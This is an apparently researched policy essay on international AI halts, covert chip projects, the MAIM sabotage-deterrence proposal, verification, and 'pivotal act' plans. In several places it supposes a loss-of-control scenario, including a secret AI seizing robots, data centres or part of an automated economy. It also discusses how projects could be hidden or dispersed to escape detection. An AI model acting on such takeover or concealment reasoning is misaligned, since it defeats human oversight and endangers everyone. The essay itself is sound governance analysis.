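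Some readers worry about private groups as much as governments. One asked the MIRI writer what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from buying up chips that the ban had made useless and hiring researchers who had lost their jobs. The writer answered that chips would still have a legal market, because people could keep running existing models in monitored facilities, and that few people have the necessary skills. A cartel could perhaps obtain several thousand chips. Under the same assumptions as before, 5,000 chips would take about four months just to repeat the training of GPT-4, so cartels look like a remote danger unless algorithms become vastly more efficient.

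After some years of a halt, the authorities would no longer know what a given number of hidden chips could achieve. One suggestion is to find out by running a closely supervised "shadow" project, restricted to the resources a cheater might have. The MIRI writer is torn about it. The project would show how urgent the search for cheaters was, but it would also develop what the agreement forbids.

### Whether the world should keep making chips

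Plan A's critics disagree about whether a hidden project would matter more or less if governments also dismantled chip production. A commenter on the scenario proposed destroying a large part of the existing chips, the factories and their equipment, and dispersing the engineers who know how to build them. If the agreement later collapsed, restarting the race would take 10 to 20 years.

A member of the Plan A team thought a halt might be as good as Plan A or better, but said it could make covert projects more useful. A secret project with 100,000 chips gives a country little advantage while everyone else has huge monitored data centres, but it might give a significant one if those data centres didn't exist. By 2040 the project could have made its algorithms 10 or 100 times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research, while diplomats were still discussing how to resume development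 safely.

The commenter was less afraid of this. Governments that had destroyed their own chip industry would obviously be serious, and the commenter put the chance that espionage would expose a cheater above 70 percent. The hidden chips would wear out and nobody could replace them. A secret AI would also have few robots or data centres to take over, whereas in Plan A it could try to seize part of an enormous automated economy. Another participant objected that frightened countries would still be tempted to cheat, because each could gain power from an AI slightly more capable than the agreed limit allowed. The commenter answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by cheating.

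The two sides are partly talking about different dangers. A hidden project's 100,000 chips would equal 0.05 percent of a world stock of 200 million, but 10 percent of a stock cut to one million. Dismantling chips therefore makes the project far more valuable to a state that wants to dominate its rivals. It doesn't speed the project up, because 100,000 chips perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP a year however many others exist. For someone who mainly fears losing control of the AI itself, dismantling is an improvement, because it removes the project's supply of spare parts and leaves the AI fewer chips to capture.

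Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought worries more about what happens to the declared chips if the deal fails. In Plan A, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the team's rule of thumb, the final stage of AI progress would then run about 25 times faster in 2033 than it would have without the deal, and about 600 times faster in 2040. A stage that might have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040. The team's main answer is that each country could destroy the other's data centres, but Davidson doubts that leaders would act in time.

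Davidson tentatively prefers to stop building chips and let software improve slowly, because governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but would hate to destroy ones they had paid for. Davidson acknowledges the drawback that software, unlike hardware, leaks to covert projects. The Plan A team puts the chance that the deal collapses at 50 percent and the chance that a hidden project succeeds at 10 percent, which favours Davidson's approach. But the 10 percent estimate assumes that most progress comes from chips a cheater cannot get. It would be higher if progress came from algorithms a cheater could copy.

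## Threats and plans to stop rival AI projects by force

A halt agreement needs somebody willing to act when inspectors find a hidden project or a country refuses to admit them. Some strategists think the threat of force could hold back dangerous AI projects even without an agreement. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

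### Deterrence by sabotage

Suppose one country is about to build superintelligence alone. If it keeps control of the AI, it may be able to dominate every other country, and if it loses control, the AI may threaten them all. Both outcomes are bad for its rivals, so they have reason to sabotage the project before it finishes. A country that expects sabotage should decide not to try to build superintelligence alone.

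Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on stopping a project in advance. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) therefore argues, in reply to critics, that MAIM can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until governments have better verification.

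In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis describes how the attacks would escalate from covert interference with training runs, to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks's main example of a project worth attacking is one that uses thousands of AI systems to fully automate AI research.

Critics distinguish the proposal's prediction from its advice. The prediction is that governments will behave this way whether or not anyone recommends it. The advice is that they should make the arrangement more stable, for instance by building data centres far from cities and telling each other which projects they would attack. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts the prediction because every major power would have to believe that superintelligence is near, and that its rivals believe this too and would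 risk war over it. He points out that North Korea built nuclear weapons after guessing correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, puts numbers on the prediction, assuming for simplicity that the United States leads:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (70 percent).
- If so, China attacks, and delays American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
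- If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25 percent, but they are one person's guesses. The second step counts only attacks that happen, so the result leaves out successful deterrence, where the threat is enough and nobody attacks.

### Seeing a project in time

MAIM fails if a rival can finish before anyone notices. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is unlikely for now. Advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground, and security at most AI companies is lax enough for foreign spies to learn a good deal. They also expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to interfere.

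Jason Ross Arnold is less confident, arguing in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and buildings are a poor guide to progress because a better algorithm can matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less hardware than its American competitors. Arnold writes that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service and recommend an attack, or they might miss a new model design and do nothing. If each side also fears that the other is about to strike, waiting for better information looks dangerous.

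The proposed trigger is also hard to observe because, as Abecassis points out, AI takes over research gradually, so a developer can keep advancing in small steps without giving its rivals a clear moment to act. Even from inside Anthropic, METR could estimate only roughly how much faster the company was improving its models. A foreign intelligence agency would usually have less information, and it would also have to decide how large a speed-up justified an attack.

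Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would know if the American power grid went down, whereas analysts would have to infer whether a company had begun automated research, and the two sides could honestly disagree.

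### Reasons to hide

A government that fears sabotage can hide its AI projects, harden them against attack or disperse them over many sites. Hardening doesn't necessarily hide a project, since inspectors regularly visited Iran's enrichment plant under the mountain at Fordow. Dispersal makes it harder to tell what the separate sites are doing together. Hiding weakens MAIM most, because the threat of an attack won't deter a government that believes nobody can find its project.

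Some analysts already recommend all three. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr wants the United States to protect itself against a first strike by "hiding, concealing and dispersing elements of an AI architecture", along with hardening and active defences. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want a more resilient AI industry, so that rivals have less to gain from attacking it. Wildeford and Delaney describe a bolder option in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. The United States would threaten massive retaliation, harden its sites and make its progress hard to judge. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

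This is advice, and Mazarr sees little sign that either government yet thinks in MAIM's terms. Still, strategists who want to prevent a war have responded to the threat of sabotage by recommending concealment, as the argument about suppression predicts. Governments might hide AI work even without this threat, to protect it from thieves or to surprise an enemy, so the threat would cause only some of the secrecy.

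Mazarr wants the United States to hide its infrastructure and learn as much as possible about China's AI programs, but if China followed the same advice, neither government could do both. As partial remedies, he proposes that the United States formally promise not to attack China's AI projects and be more open about its intentions. A government could also hide where its computers are while letting foreigners test its models, but the foreigners would have to trust that it had shown them its best ones.

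MAIM works best when AI projects are easy to spy on and sabotage, so, as Delaney notes, its supporters should oppose the strictest cybersecurity for AI companies. But a company that foreign intelligence agencies can penetrate may also have its models stolen. A covert laboratory could then start from a stolen model, which would raise r′, its chance of reaching a dangerous capability. Inspectors could give rivals the information they would get by spying, without weakening the company's security against everyone else.

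Hendrycks and Khoja treat hardening partly as useful evidence. They argue that a government that spends heavily on protecting its project has less to spend on research, and that if it also refuses to negotiate, its rivals will know it is hostile and can consider stronger action. But a frightened government with no wish to dominate the world would also have good reason to put its data centres underground once a rival had threatened to bomb them.

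Their longer-term remedy is verification, including AI-assisted inspections of data centres and ways to confirm where chips are. They think governments will accept such measures only if they have a strong reason to, such as the danger of mutual sabotage. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a government would threaten sabotage to obtain inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It could avoid this problem by threatening other targets, but he regards that as close to blackmail and likely to meet resistance.

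He proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, because both are easier to see than automated research. A commenter defending MAIM in a reply to Wildeford and Delaney conceded that hardening, dispersal and concealment were attractive ways to defeat it, but suggested that governments could threaten any project that tried to build a large underground data centre. Excavation on that scale is fairly easy to notice. However, drawing the line early also stops a lot of harmless AI work, and it does nothing about chips that a government has already hidden.

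Secrecy aside, sabotage might not achieve much. Developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier copy. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have. In the war games he had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues criticised MAIM soon after it was published, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Summarising that critique, Mazarr says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also object that a country that gives in loses its program, just as it would if attacked, so it may as well carry on and hope to keep it.

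### Force behind an agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an agreement that would back up inspections with force. The coalition would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions against a violator, and could go as far as destroying its AI infrastructure. According to MIRI, governments that feared extinction would probably also tell countries outside the agreement to let the coalition monitor their AI infrastructure or expect it to do almost anything to stop them, even at the risk of military retaliation. Yudkowsky had already written in *Time* magazine in 2023 that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

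Members would face pressure too. If ordinary inspections left doubts, governments would have to accept more intrusive ones until the other members were satisfied. The MIRI post calls this "verification at gunpoint". It puts the burden of proof on the country under inspection. Iraq could not meet that burden in 2003, although its weapons were gone. A country might find it even harder to prove that none of its scientists was doing forbidden AI research, particularly while MIRI has no working definition of that research.

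It is also doubtful that anyone would carry out such a threat against a nuclear power. In discussing MAIM, Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Threats of force are most believable against countries without nuclear weapons, but most of those countries have few advanced chips. Between the United States and China, the agreement would have to depend mainly on both governments wanting it.

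MIRI expects that leaders who believe superintelligence would kill everybody will accept the risk of war. But such leaders would need little persuading to stop their own projects. The threats would be aimed at leaders who don't believe it, who would see an attack on their data centres as ordinary aggression.

### What a threat teaches developers about openness

A government could attack a foreign AI project because it has become too capable, or because its owners refuse inspection. Which reason governments act on affects whether other developers are willing to disclose their work. Under the basic form of MAIM, governments attack projects for their capability, so a developer that reports its progress and location helps its rivals decide when and where to strike. Reporting the same information would protect the developer if governments attacked only projects that refused inspection. Israel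 bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor while it was a declared site under safeguards, and Iraq's next nuclear program was secret.

The rule matters a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a hidden project is worth 100 to a government if it survives, but there is a 60 percent chance that someone will find and destroy it. Hiding it is then worth 40 on average. Declared work is worth less because the government has to respect limits.

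| Rule | Value of declared work if left alone | Chance of attack on it | Expected value of declaring | Expected value of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack any project that seems too capable | 60 | 50% | 30 | 40 |
| Attack only those who refuse inspection | 60 | 5% | 57 | 40 |
| The same, with nearly all advanced work banned | 20 | 5% | 19 | 40 |
| The same ban, with a further loss of 40 for anyone caught hiding | 20 | 5% | 19 | 16 |

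The government hides its work in the first row and declares it in the second. The third row resembles MIRI's halt, under which an ambitious government keeps very little of what it wants by accepting inspection. Destroying hidden projects is then too weak a penalty, so the coalition has to threaten more, such as lasting sanctions. This helps explain why MIRI's ultimatum is so severe. Plan A lets companies keep building under inspection, so milder threats can be enough, but it also allows the development that MIRI wants to stop.

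The 5 percent chance of attack on declared work matters as much as the penalties. In the second row, declaring stops being worthwhile once that chance rises above one in three. Israel began bombing Iran on the day inspectors had arranged to see a newly declared plant, so governments will find it hard to believe a promise to spare projects that accept inspection. Attackers also make mistakes, especially if they act on the ambiguous signs that Arnold describes.

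Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to become a system of agreed limits and inspections. It would then mostly punish refusal, so developers would have reason to be open. The dangerous period is before then, while governments are threatening projects they can't yet inspect. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller lists reassurance and rewards as one way to avert attacks on AI projects, alongside defence and the threat of retaliation. In the table, rewards would raise the value of declared work, making openness more attractive without making anyone more afraid.

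### The pivotal act

A developer might also plan to stop its rivals itself. Yudkowsky uses the term "pivotal act" for an action in which the first developers of very powerful AI use it to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), is burning all the world's GPUs. He meant this as an illustration of how much power such an act would need, not as a proposal.

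The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in a 2022 essay, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, that planning to stop rival AI projects by force does harm long before anyone can carry out the plan. Such a plan might involve hacking competitors, destroying their hardware or threatening them until they shut down. A laboratory with that aim, he argued, has to hire people who will accept a hostile attitude towards the rest of the world. Other institutions will then distrust it and decline to work with it. As the laboratory grows, its staff will distrust one another, because newcomers who question the plan look like outsiders. If the laboratory builds a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can defend themselves.

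The last point resembles Aum Shinrikyo's rush to attack before a police raid, but with a far more powerful technology. Distrust would also make both sides more secretive. The laboratory would hide how close it was, because a foreign government could hardly tell a plan to disable every rival's chips from a plan to rule the world, and under MAIM would have strong reason to sabotage the laboratory. Rivals would hide and disperse their computers to survive. Admitting inspectors would not protect them, because the laboratory intends to shut them down however careful or open they are.

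Rivals may suspect such plans even where none exist. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei's remark that, because AI can help build smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Amodei did not say that Anthropic would shut down rival projects, but a competitor in Beijing might still feel threatened.

Yudkowsky argues that a pivotal act is needed because a careful first developer does not make the world safe. He expects that two years after the first developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. To illustrate with an invented figure, suppose each of those five independently has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. Even if the first developer made no mistakes, the chance of a catastrophe would still be about 67 percent unless someone stopped the others.

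Critch agrees that somebody has to prevent the spread of dangerous AI, but denies that one laboratory has to do it alone. Governments could control the hardware, and developers could help by showing them what the technology can do. He later described this as a "pivotal process", in which many institutions take steps that people can regard as legitimate. He is convincing about who should do the job, but his answer doesn't solve the timing problem if governments take longer than two years.

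The costs he describes are also more certain than the benefit. If ten laboratories adopted the plan, each would give the other nine a reason to hurry and hide their work, but at most one could carry it out. That laboratory would be using a very powerful AI for the first time, in haste and against the whole world's opposition. Yudkowsky himself now campaigns for an international ban, which would still require force against developers who refuse to stop, but governments could announce the rules in advance and leave alone anyone who followed them.
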